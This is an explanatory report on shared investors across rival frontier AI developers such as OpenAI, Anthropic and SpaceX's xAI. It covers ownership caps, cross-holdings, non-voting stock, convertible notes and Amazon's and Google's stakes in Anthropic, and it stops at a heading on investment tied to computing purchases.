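# Limits on Shared Investors Across Competing Frontier AI Developers

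## What is a limit on shared investors?

A limit on shared investors is a rule that stops one investor from owning more than a set share of two or more competing companies. Most industries have no such rule, so a fund may buy shares in every airline or supermarket chain in a country, and many funds do. A few industries have one. In the European Union, for instance, anyone who owns 5% of one credit rating agency (a company that grades how likely borrowers are to repay their debts) may not own 5% of another.

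The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have no such rule, although they have many owners in common: roughly 90 investment firms have put money into both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to NDTV's *OpenAI And Anthropic Vying For Funding, But Whose Side Are Investors On?*

### What a share of stock carries

A share of stock is part ownership of a company, and it usually brings several rights. Holders have a claim on profits, which they receive through dividends or a higher price when they sell, and a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board of directors. A large investor in a private company can often also see figures that the public cannot. OpenAI, for example, gives certain financial data only to backers who have invested above a certain sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*.

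A company can separate a share's claim on profits from its vote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock. A Class A share has a claim on profits and one vote. A Class N share has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the founders organised, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally but no claim on profits. How much of Anthropic an investor owns therefore depends on whether ownership means money or votes, and anyone who writes a limit on ownership has to define the term.

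### Two ferry companies

An invented example illustrates the terms. Harbour Ferries and Strait Ferries compete for passengers on the same crossing. Harbour's founder, Lund, holds 55% of its shares, and a pension fund holds 10%. Strait holds 15%, all of it non-voting stock, and small savers hold the rest. The pension fund also owns 10% of Strait.

Lund has *control* of Harbour, meaning the power to decide its strategy. A majority of the votes is the plainest route to control but not the only one. Under US securities rules, control is the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, by contract or by other means, as the US government explained in a note for the OECD's *Hearing on Common Ownership by institutional investors and its impact on competition* (2017). (The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies.)

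The pension fund is a *shared investor*, meaning that it holds a financial stake in two or more competing firms. Harbour and Strait therefore have *common ownership*. They need not have the same boss, although the phrase suggests that in ordinary speech. In its note to the OECD, the US government used the term only for cases in which none of the investor's stakes is large enough to give control.

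Strait's 15% of Harbour is a *cross-holding*, a stake that one competitor holds directly in another. It is also a *passive stake*, a holding that brings a share of profits but little or no say in how the firm is run. The pension fund's shares do have votes, but its stake may be passive in practice if the fund never uses them to steer the company. Under US rules on merger notices, a buyer holds shares solely for investment if it has no intention of taking part in the firm's basic business decisions. A buyer's intention is much harder to check than whether its shares have votes.

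The reason to limit the pension fund is that it can lose money when Harbour competes with Strait. Suppose, leaving aside Strait's own stake, that Harbour cuts its fares, earns an extra €1 million and takes €1.5 million of profit from Strait. (The sums differ because passengers keep some of the money.) Lund gains €550,000. The pension fund gains €100,000 on its Harbour shares but loses €150,000 on its Strait shares, so the fare cut leaves it €50,000 worse off. Economists disagree about whether a fund with a tenth of the shares could do anything about that when a founder holds a majority.

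The cross-holding raises a slightly different worry, which is that a passive stake changes how its owner behaves. Strait has no vote at Harbour and cannot tell it what to charge. But every passenger Strait wins from Harbour now lowers the value of its 15% stake a little, so Strait has less reason to compete hard.

### Three kinds of rule

Governments have dealt with overlapping owners in three quite different ways.

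An *ownership cap* across rival firms forbids holdings above a set level. One example is the EU's rule for credit rating agencies, which appears as Article 6a in the rulebook of ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. The rule applies whether or not the investor has done anything wrong. The wider regulation aims to keep the agencies independent, avoid conflicts of interest, and protect consumers and investors (European Union, 2024). These aims do not include low prices, so a cap can serve other purposes.

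A ban on backing several rival bidders covers a single auction or tender. A government that sells radio frequencies or invites offers for a building contract relies on the bidders to compete, and someone who owned two of them could have one hold back. The organiser can therefore turn away applicants that share an owner. The ban applies during the sale and need not stop an investor from owning part of both the winner and the loser a year later.

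General competition law, by contrast, sets no fixed percentage at which a stake becomes unlawful. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids buying all or any part of a company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. Officials and judges must assess the likely effects of each purchase on its own facts.

Choosing between a cap and a test of effects partly means choosing which mistakes to accept. Under a 5% cap, a harmless investor with 6% has to reduce its stake, while a troublesome one with 4% may keep its stake. A test of effects could in principle get both cases right, but it needs evidence of how a particular stake changes a particular market, and there may be little such evidence while the market is new.

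### The parts of a cap

A cap must include five things: a list of rivals, a threshold, an attribution rule, exemptions, and a remedy for when an investor exceeds the limit. Article 6a is a short example that contains most of them.

A limit on shared investors must first list the rivals it covers, because its other terms depend on that list. Two ferry companies on one crossing are easy to name. The EU regulation covers ratings from agencies registered in the Union, so officials can start from the register. In an industry without a register or a licence, the drafter must define which firms count, and a company near the edge of the definition will have good reason to argue that it falls outside.

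Article 6a sets a threshold of 5% of either the capital or the voting rights. An investor who reaches it in one agency may not reach it in any other, and may not appoint or remove another agency's board members, sit on its board or control it. Because the rule limits only the stakes held in additional agencies, an investor may own all of one agency and 4.9% of each competitor, or 4.9% of every agency. A drafter who wanted to prevent this could instead cap an investor's total stake across all rivals.

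An *attribution rule* determines which holdings count toward the cap and who they belong to. Without one, the pension fund in the ferry example could split its 10% of Strait among three subsidiaries and stay below 5% in each. Article 6a addresses one version of this problem by treating a 5% stake in a company that controls a rating agency like a 5% stake in the agency itself. Drafters can also borrow the term "affiliate" from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on AI safety disclosures, which defines it as a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. A cap could treat all affiliates as one investor and add up their holdings.

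Attribution also covers what counts as a holding, which can change the figures substantially. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when trading began. It also had convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Full conversion would have raised its stake to 23.6%, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon would therefore exceed a 20% cap only if the rule counted the notes as shares.

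Exemptions usually concern funds that spread their money widely. Under Article 6a, a person with 5% of one agency may still have money in a diversified scheme, such as a pension fund, that owns part of another agency, provided the person has no significant influence over the scheme's business. This wording protects the person saving through the fund, but it does not clearly protect a fund that itself buys 5% of two agencies. The difference matters because large funds are the typical shared investors in listed companies. A cap might have little effect if it exempted all of them, but could affect ordinary retirement savings if it exempted none.

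The last part of a limit is the remedy. Article 6a contains only the prohibition, so the consequences of a breach have to come from elsewhere. A government could order the investor to sell, suspend the votes above the limit, impose a fine, or withhold a licence from the firm. Suspending votes would stop an investor from influencing a company but would leave the investor's profits, and so its incentives, unchanged. It would also have no effect on non-voting stock. A forced sale would remove both the influence and the incentive, but the US government warned in its OECD note that making institutional investors sell could have a significant effect on capital markets.

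### Frontier AI developers and their need for money

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceX's AI division. California law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The law places extra duties on large developers, and an analysis for the California Assembly gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue. Someone drafting a cap on stakes in rival developers could start with this definition, but would also need to address whether the companies compete, since two companies that train very large models may not sell to the same customers.

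These firms need outside money mainly because they must commit to computing power long before customers pay for what it produces. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. Four quarters of revenue at the pace of July to September would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due on those commitments alone. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, so the gap may close.

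OpenAI's finances are tighter. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Google can pay for its models with money from its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund theirs.

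Few investors can supply sums this large. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering and a private sale alongside it had raised about $119.5 billion before fees, a small part of which went to selling shareholders. Seven companies bought the $26 billion of non-voting stock in the private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them are *supplier-investors*, companies that own part of an AI developer and also sell it chips or cloud computing. Google also competes with Anthropic, so its stake is a cross-holding, like Strait's stake in Harbour.

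Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, used to back only one company in a field by custom, partly so that founders wouldn't worry about a shared investor passing their secrets to a rival. The Los Angeles Times described this custom breaking down in early 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic both sought enormous sums and the funds grew too large to stay out of either. The custom was never required by a legal rule, and no legal rule has replaced it.

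As of December 2026, no law caps the stakes that one investor may hold across rival frontier AI developers. Existing merger law focuses largely on control, and *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) argues that the industry can stay concentrated around a few providers of capital and computing "in breach of no single rule". *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that US authorities could unwind the cross-holdings under existing antitrust laws, in which case a new cap might be unnecessary. In Congress, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that would bar AI companies from holding equity in one another. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework and not yet a bill, and that it does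 not define "AI company", so it does not settle which companies count as rivals.

There is a case for not limiting shared investors. The French Treasury's *Common Ownership and Competition* (2022) says that the growth of institutional shareholding, which brings common ownership with it, has made finance cheaper for companies. It also warns that this overlap could harm competition, particularly in concentrated markets. Both points are especially relevant to frontier AI, which has few competitors and a very large need for finance. The open questions are whether there should be a cap and whether, under one, developers could still raise the money they need from investors who had to choose between them.

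## Who owns stakes in more than one frontier AI developer?

The investors who would have to choose between developers under a cap include four of the world's largest technology companies, many of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms and a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi. Most hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some also hold shares in SpaceX, which became a frontier AI developer in February 2026 when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

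No public register lists these holdings, and the available figures vary in quality. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's final prospectus gives percentages only for Amazon and Google because it need not name most holders below 5%. Sums for the smaller holders come from press reports. OpenAI is still private, so the most reliable figure for its ownership comes from Microsoft's accounts, which Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) describes. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) gives the sums that other technology companies promised OpenAI in February 2026. For SpaceX, Mint's *Alphabet's $900 million SpaceX bet soars to $94 billion* draws on the quarterly reports that large investors file in the United States. Several venture firms are known to hold a stake of unknown size. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon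 Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a reprint of a New York Times article, names some of them, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* names others.

The table lists the main investors with stakes in at least two of the three companies. A dash means that no stake is confirmed, though one may exist.

| Holder | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
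| Microsoft | 24% (September 2026) | $5bn (by March 2026), plus part of the $26bn private sale (November 2026) | – | Infobae; Siegler; Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | $15bn, with $35bn more on conditions (February 2026) | 14.6% (November 2026) | – | Siegler; Lichtenberg |
| Google | – | 13.4% (November 2026) | 551.2m shares, about 4% (June 2026) | Lichtenberg; Mint |
| Nvidia | $30bn (February 2026) | $10bn (by March 2026), plus part of the private sale (November 2026) | – | Siegler; Lichtenberg |
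| Sequoia Capital | Investor since 2021 | $3bn (2026) | Size unknown (2026) | Los Angeles Times; Asianet Newsable; Morningstar |
| Founders Fund | Size unknown (2026) | Size unknown (2026) | Size unknown (2026) | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Morningstar |
| Iconiq | Size unknown (early 2026) | $6bn (2025) | – | Los Angeles Times; Asianet Newsable |
| Coatue | Size unknown (2026) | $4.75bn (since 2025) | – | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Asianet Newsable |
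| Altimeter | Size unknown (early 2026) | $2bn (May 2026) | – | Los Angeles Times; Asianet Newsable |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Size unknown (early 2026) | – | Size unknown (2026) | Los Angeles Times; Morningstar |
| Thrive Capital | Size unknown (2026) | None (June 2026) | Size unknown (2026) | NDTV; Morningstar |
| MGX | Size unknown (early 2026) | In talks (early 2026) | Through xAI, size unknown (early 2026) | Los Angeles Times |

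### Cloud and chip companies

Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, Infobae reports. Microsoft gave no reason for the latest fall. The usual cause is dilution, which happens when a company sells new shares and existing shareholders who don't buy any end up owning a smaller percentage.

Dilution also makes estimates of the other holders' stakes unreliable. In March, Siegler estimated that Amazon would own about 6% of OpenAI and Nvidia about 4% if all the promised money arrived. By the same calculation, Microsoft would own about 23%, two percentage points below the June figure. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI had not issued all the new shares by June. Amazon had agreed to pay only $15 billion of its $50 billion upfront, which would have bought about 1.8% of the company.

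Amazon and Microsoft therefore both own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but Amazon owns much more of Anthropic and Microsoft much more of OpenAI. If OpenAI took $100 of value from Anthropic, Amazon would lose $14.60 on its Anthropic stake and gain roughly $1.80 on its OpenAI stake. Microsoft would gain $24 on OpenAI and lose a dollar or two on Anthropic, since its $5 billion bought about 1.3% of Anthropic at the early 2026 valuation. By Siegler's estimates, Nvidia's stakes were much closer in size, at about 4% of OpenAI and 2.6% of Anthropic. Nvidia also sells chips whichever company does better.

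Google has the most complicated position, because it competes with Anthropic and SpaceX and owns part of each. It put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the public offering and roughly $10 billion more in the private sale alongside it, according to Lichtenberg. Google invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, when SpaceX made rockets and had no AI business, and still held 6.11% of the company at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). SpaceX then bought xAI, which gave Google a stake in a rival AI developer without it buying any more shares.

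Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported holding 551.2 million SpaceX shares at the end of June. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended draft of its prospectus, has no entry for Google in its ownership table, but it lists about 12.5 billion shares outstanding in May 2026. Alphabet's holding is about 4.4% of that total, and slightly less once the new shares from the public offering are counted. The fall from 6.11% probably came mostly from the xAI deal, if SpaceX paid for it in new shares.

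The cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI also have large commercial contracts with them. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, Lichtenberg reports. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae. A rule that made these investors sell their shares would leave the contracts in place.

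### Venture capital firms and hedge funds

Most shared investors, by number, are funds. Using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, WIRED found in June 2026 that roughly 90 investors had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's, NDTV reported. Nearly 30 were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their investments. The other 60 or so were venture firms and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies), which used to back only one of several competing companies.

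A later PitchBook tally, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. They made up about 41% of OpenAI's investors and 32% of Anthropic's, almost the same proportions as in June. The rise from 90 to 95 is poor evidence that the overlap is deepening, because both companies had more investors by then.

Counting shared investors ignores the size of their stakes. SV Angel, which made small investments in both companies, counts as much as Sequoia, which has reportedly put $3 billion into Anthropic. PitchBook's list also includes firms that bought shares second-hand from employees or early backers and may have no dealings with the company. Some shared investors are probably missing, because private deals are hard to track. Neither count covers SpaceX or Google. An index that weights each stake by its size would be more informative,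 but it would require figures that private companies rarely publish.

Known investments suggest that the technology companies matter far more than their number implies. Iconiq, Coatue, Sequoia and Altimeter have together invested a little under $16 billion in Anthropic, according to figures that Asianet Newsable collected. Amazon alone has invested about $18 billion. A few early funds have made large gains on much smaller investments. Menlo Ventures, for example, invested about $1 billion and held a stake worth about $14 billion before the offering. Even so, Anthropic's prospectus lists no fund as a holder of 5% or more.

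If a government copied the EU's limit for credit rating agencies, 5% in each of two rivals, and applied it to AI, it would therefore cover almost none of these funds. Among the holders in the table, Amazon would come closest to exceeding the limit, with 14.6% of Anthropic and perhaps 6% of OpenAI once it has paid the full $50 billion. Google's 4% of SpaceX is below the limit, but Google also owns all of its own AI business, and a drafter would have to decide whether that counts as a stake in a rival.

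### Sovereign funds and index funds

MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, is the clearest case of a state-backed investor with stakes in several developers. It owns part of OpenAI, works with it on the Stargate data centre project, and also invested in xAI. In early 2026 it was in talks to put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some other governments have a large stake in one developer. GIC, which invests for Singapore, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund held SpaceX shares worth $26.3 billion at the end of June, Mint reports. Either fund may also own part of a second developer, but this is not confirmed.

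An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's size, so it automatically becomes a shared investor once two rivals are on the list. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. BlackRock, which runs many index funds, reported holding 51.0 million SpaceX shares at the end of June, about 0.4% of the company. That figure covers the whole firm, including shares that BlackRock's managers picked themselves. Comparable figures for Anthropic do not exist yet. Large investors report their holdings within six weeks of the end of each quarter, so the first reports since Anthropic went public are due by mid-February 2027.

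These funds already have an indirect interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the listed technology giants. Suppose an index fund owns 7% each of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, so the fund indirectly owns about 2% of Anthropic. Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI, so the fund indirectly owns about 1.7% of OpenAI. Whether these interests count toward a cap depends on the attribution rule. The EU's wording counts only interests held through companies that control the developer, so it would exclude the fund's interest in Anthropic, which neither Amazon nor Google controls.

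### How the one-firm custom gave way

Venture firms had a practical reason to back only one company in each field, because investing in a direct competitor was a clear conflict of interest. A firm would take a large stake, put a partner on the board and give advice, so it knew the company's plans and had a lot to lose if a competitor won. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public in 2012, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber in 2019. Each had a partner on the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

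AI developers then grew too expensive for the old arrangement. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public and Uber about $20 billion, while Anthropic raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion before either had listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's offering, a stake like Accel's in Facebook would be worth about $170 billion, more than Anthropic had raised from all its investors. A few firms found ways to remain large holders of one company. In 2024 Menlo Ventures pooled money from many small investors in a $750 million vehicle to buy more of Anthropic, and Thrive Capital set up a similar vehicle for OpenAI. Many other firms settled for a modest stake in each developer.

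A small stake makes the conflict less serious, at least over confidential information. Angel investors usually own too little of a big company to have any right to see its figures, according to the Los Angeles Times. Conflicts tend to arise when a firm has larger stakes in two competitors. Some firms then assign different partners to each investment and bar them from sharing what they learn. Outsiders can't easily check whether the partners comply. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told the newspaper that some start-ups had discussed enforcing confidentiality agreements.

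Sound Ventures, which belongs to the Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary, was among the first firms to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already invested in OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pitched to Oseary in about 2023. By one investor's account, more than 20 venture firms had turned Anthropic down, so it had reason to be flexible about taking money from a rival's investor. Sound Ventures first got permission from both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a person familiar with the matter told the New York Times. Such consent is a kind of private regulation that works only as long as each company can do without the investor's money.

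In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later testified under oath, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there was no general ban, but that investors with access to confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. By his account, investors could still hold stakes in both OpenAI and its competitors.

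Whichever account is right, the condition did not keep OpenAI's backers out of Anthropic. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. Both were set to join Anthropic's funding round in early 2026. Altimeter planned to invest more than $200 million, and by May it had reportedly invested $2 billion. Ethan Choi of Khosla Ventures told Bloomberg that "some VC firms have lowered the bar for conflicts."

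Iconiq had invested in Anthropic and also owned part of Statsig, a smaller company. When OpenAI bought Statsig, Iconiq gained a stake in OpenAI. As with Google and SpaceX, a takeover created the overlap, so a cap that only stopped investors from buying shares would not have covered either case.

Investors in competing developers have offered two main defences. Brad Gerstner, Altimeter's founder, argued in 2024 that good companies win or lose on their merits, whoever their investors are. That may be true, but it doesn't address a founder's fear that a backer will pass on plans or favour the other investment. The second defence is that OpenAI and Anthropic serve different markets, since ChatGPT is largely a consumer product and Anthropic has aimed at software developers. This was more convincing a few years ago, before OpenAI began promoting its own tool for developers and Claude became popular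 with consumers.

As the argument about markets shows, the meaning of "competitor" can vary widely when investors define it for themselves. Ryan Daniels, a founder of the legal AI company Crosby, offered a sensible test: two companies compete if a customer who buys from one no longer needs the other. By that test, Daniels said, Crosby did not compete with Harvey, another legal AI company that Sequoia backs. Someone drafting a limit on shared investors could use the test, but the result could change whenever a developer launched a product.

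The funds within a single investment firm may not act as one investor. After Andreessen Horowitz backed Ambience Healthcare, the firm's growth fund invested in a competitor, Abridge, without the approval of its healthcare fund. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm later helped lead Ambience's next funding round. OpenAI and Anthropic have more bargaining power than a medical start-up, but they also need far more money, which makes it hard to turn investors away.

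### Firms that still back one side

A few firms have kept to the old custom of not backing competitors. As of June 2026, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst had invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI, according to NDTV. Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, described the firm's investors as "serial monogamists". Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, said that a firm that already owns part of a winner risks ruining that relationship if it invests in a competitor. Early backers with large gains have the most to protect, so their loyalty may be poor evidence of what a new investor would do.

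Some investors with only one confirmed stake have also put in very large sums. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company, once it had paid its part of the February round, according to Siegler. That total is equivalent to about a third of the $180 billion that OpenAI had raised by the second half of 2026. A developer can evidently raise a great deal of money without sharing every investor with its rivals, although few investors are as large or as willing to take risks as SoftBank.

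Whether an investor has backed only one competitor also depends on which companies count as competitors. Khosla Ventures backs a single developer of large models but several makers of AI coding tools, including Cognition, Replit and Lovable. Vinod Khosla says these toolmakers are pursuing very different markets. Thrive has not invested in Anthropic, but Morningstar names it among the top investors in SpaceX. Thrive has therefore held stakes in two frontier AI developers since SpaceX bought xAI.

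## How can an investor hold a large stake without control?

Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, but it has no vote, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Mint's *Explained*. Several instruments let an investor hold a stake like this by buying only some of the rights that normally come with ownership, and they keep the investor below different legal thresholds.

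### Non-voting stock

An investor who accepts non-voting stock gives up any say over who sits on the board, but keeps a full claim on profits and avoids rules that count votes. Cloud companies have repeatedly invested in AI developers through non-voting preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold. This structure has historically kept the deals out of formal merger review, though competition authorities have still paid attention to them, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

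Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares become voting Class A shares only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't get votes by waiting or by passing its shares to a subsidiary. But the buyer will be able to vote the shares, so Amazon need not sell them at a discount for lacking votes. Amazon can't sell yet, because agreements with the banks that ran the public offering block all sales for the first 27 days and some for up to a year, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*.

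Amazon gave up limited voting power by holding Class N shares instead of Class A shares. Based on figures in Financial Express, Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and unvested awards. Amazon holds more shares, 1.94 billion, all Class N. But the founders' Class F share leaves only 49.9% of the votes on general matters for all Class A shares combined. If Amazon's shares had been Class A, they would have carried roughly a tenth of the votes, and the founders could still have outvoted all other shareholders combined.

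Outside investors can't choose most of the board either. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Employees will get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. While this structure lasts, nobody can gain control of Anthropic by buying its stock on the market. A cap that applied only to voting power would not affect Amazon or Google, since neither has a voting stake.

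### Convertible notes

The holder of a convertible note remains a lender until it converts the note into shares. It is entitled to repayment, ahead of shareholders if the borrower fails, but it cannot vote or receive dividends as a shareholder would. Because it holds no shares yet, it stays below any threshold that counts only issued shares.

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae. At the public offering price of $83, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price was worth almost $40. In early 2026, Amazon exchanged some of the notes for non-voting preferred stock, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). At the public offering, it converted preferred stock and more of the notes into Class N shares.

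Amazon kept the remaining notes, which would convert into about 1.5 billion more shares and raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Lichtenberg calculates that those extra shares were worth roughly $128 billion at the offering price. Because the conversion prices are far below the market price, the notes gain or lose value almost exactly as the shares would. thezvi recommends treating them as already converted. The 23.6% figure is therefore a better guide to Amazon's incentives than 14.6%.

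The notes have sometimes been the larger part of Amazon's position. At the end of June 2026, Amazon valued its notes at $97.9 billion and its preferred stock at $92.5 billion, according to INDmoney. A rule that ignored notes would have excluded more than half of the position's value.

### Anthropic's private ownership caps

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert its notes only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic, which seems inconsistent with a holding of 14.6%. Timing can't explain the difference, because the new shares in the offering lowered Amazon's percentage. Lichtenberg doesn't give the share count behind the 12% test, so any explanation is an inference from other figures.

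Amazon's 12% limit may be measured against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has not issued yet. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion in issue. A diluted count would add shares that employees and noteholders could still receive. On that basis Anthropic was worth about $1,405 billion at $78 a share, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, which implies about 18 billion shares and a 10.8% stake for Amazon. Amazon would be at its limit if the count were about 16.2 billion, which would include only some of the potential shares.

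Alternatively, the limit may cover only the shares that Amazon obtains from notes. Newsquawk reports that Amazon also bought $10 billion of preferred stock outright in the second quarter of 2026. If those purchases account for the extra 2.6%, Amazon paid about $29 a share on average, which is plausible because Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the first half of the year. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, describes the 12% as a ceiling on conversions, which fits this explanation. Lichtenberg's description of a limit on Amazon's whole stake fits the larger share count better. The arithmetic doesn't settle which reading is right, but it shows that a percentage cap means little unless the drafter defines both the holding and the total.

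Google's stake in Anthropic has a separate limit of 14.99%, Infobae reports. Court filings that the New York Times obtained in 2025 already gave Google's ceiling as 15% and its stake as 14%, according to Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*. Google now owns 13.4%. Anthropic's registration statement allowed Google to buy up to $20 billion of further notes, less whatever it spent in the private sale, so it has about $10 billion left to invest. If it spent all of that on shares at the offering price, it would own about 14.1%, which is below the limit, assuming the limit is based on the number of shares in issue.

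Both limits are ownership caps that private companies wrote for themselves, and at least one of them is easy to lift. Amazon "has elected not to waive" its limit, according to the amended filing quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. This implies that Amazon, the investor under the cap, had the right to waive it. Amazon loses little by waiting, because the notes keep gaining value with the shares, and a smaller reported stake may attract less attention from regulators. Infobae doesn't report who could waive Google's limit. The parties to a contract can generally agree to change it, and a competitor or customer would normally have no right to object.

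The limits are also narrow. Each applies to one investor's stake in one company, so Amazon could buy any amount of OpenAI without getting closer to its 12% limit at Anthropic. Neither limit restricts the investor's cloud contracts with Anthropic, and Amazon's lets it profit from notes it hasn't converted. The caps may prevent any outside shareholder from dominating Anthropic, but they do nothing to keep Anthropic and OpenAI independent of each other.

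### Pooled vehicles, observers and revenue shares

A pooled vehicle is a company or partnership that buys shares in one firm on behalf of many investors. The investors get the gains, less the manager's fees, but give up the vote and any direct dealings with the firm. The vehicle usually counts as one holder on the firm's list of shareholders. This helps a private firm stay below the number of holders, generally 2,000, at which US securities law requires it to register its shares and publish accounts. One fund held a $134 million Anthropic stake, about 18% of the fund's assets, through such a vehicle, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

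Developers don't always welcome these arrangements. According to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), Anthropic was eager to limit them in its $13 billion funding round of 2025, when it had more willing investors than it needed. They also make a cap harder to apply, because an attribution rule could reasonably assign the shares either to the manager, who decides when to sell and may hold any votes, or to the investors, who bear the losses.

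A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but can't vote. US law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two large competing companies. An observer is not a director, so an investor can appoint one to avoid that rule and still learn much of what a director learns. Observers also don't owe the company the duty of loyalty that directors do, although companies often keep the right to exclude them from sensitive discussions. Google had no observer at Anthropic in 2025, according to the court filings that Siegler describes, and Amazon has none either.

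An investor can also negotiate a share of a developer's revenue or profits. This is a contract, not stock, so thresholds expressed in shares don't apply to it. The holder gets regular payments but no vote, and usually has no claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Unlike a profit share, a revenue share pays out even when the developer loses money.

The fees that cloud companies charge for selling Claude work in much the same way. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through cloud marketplaces and paid roughly $351 million of that in fees, or 16 cents per dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year. In return for the fees, the cloud companies find customers and collect the bills. The fees also give Amazon and Google an interest in Claude's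 sales that doesn't depend on owning shares.

### Investment tied to purchases of computing

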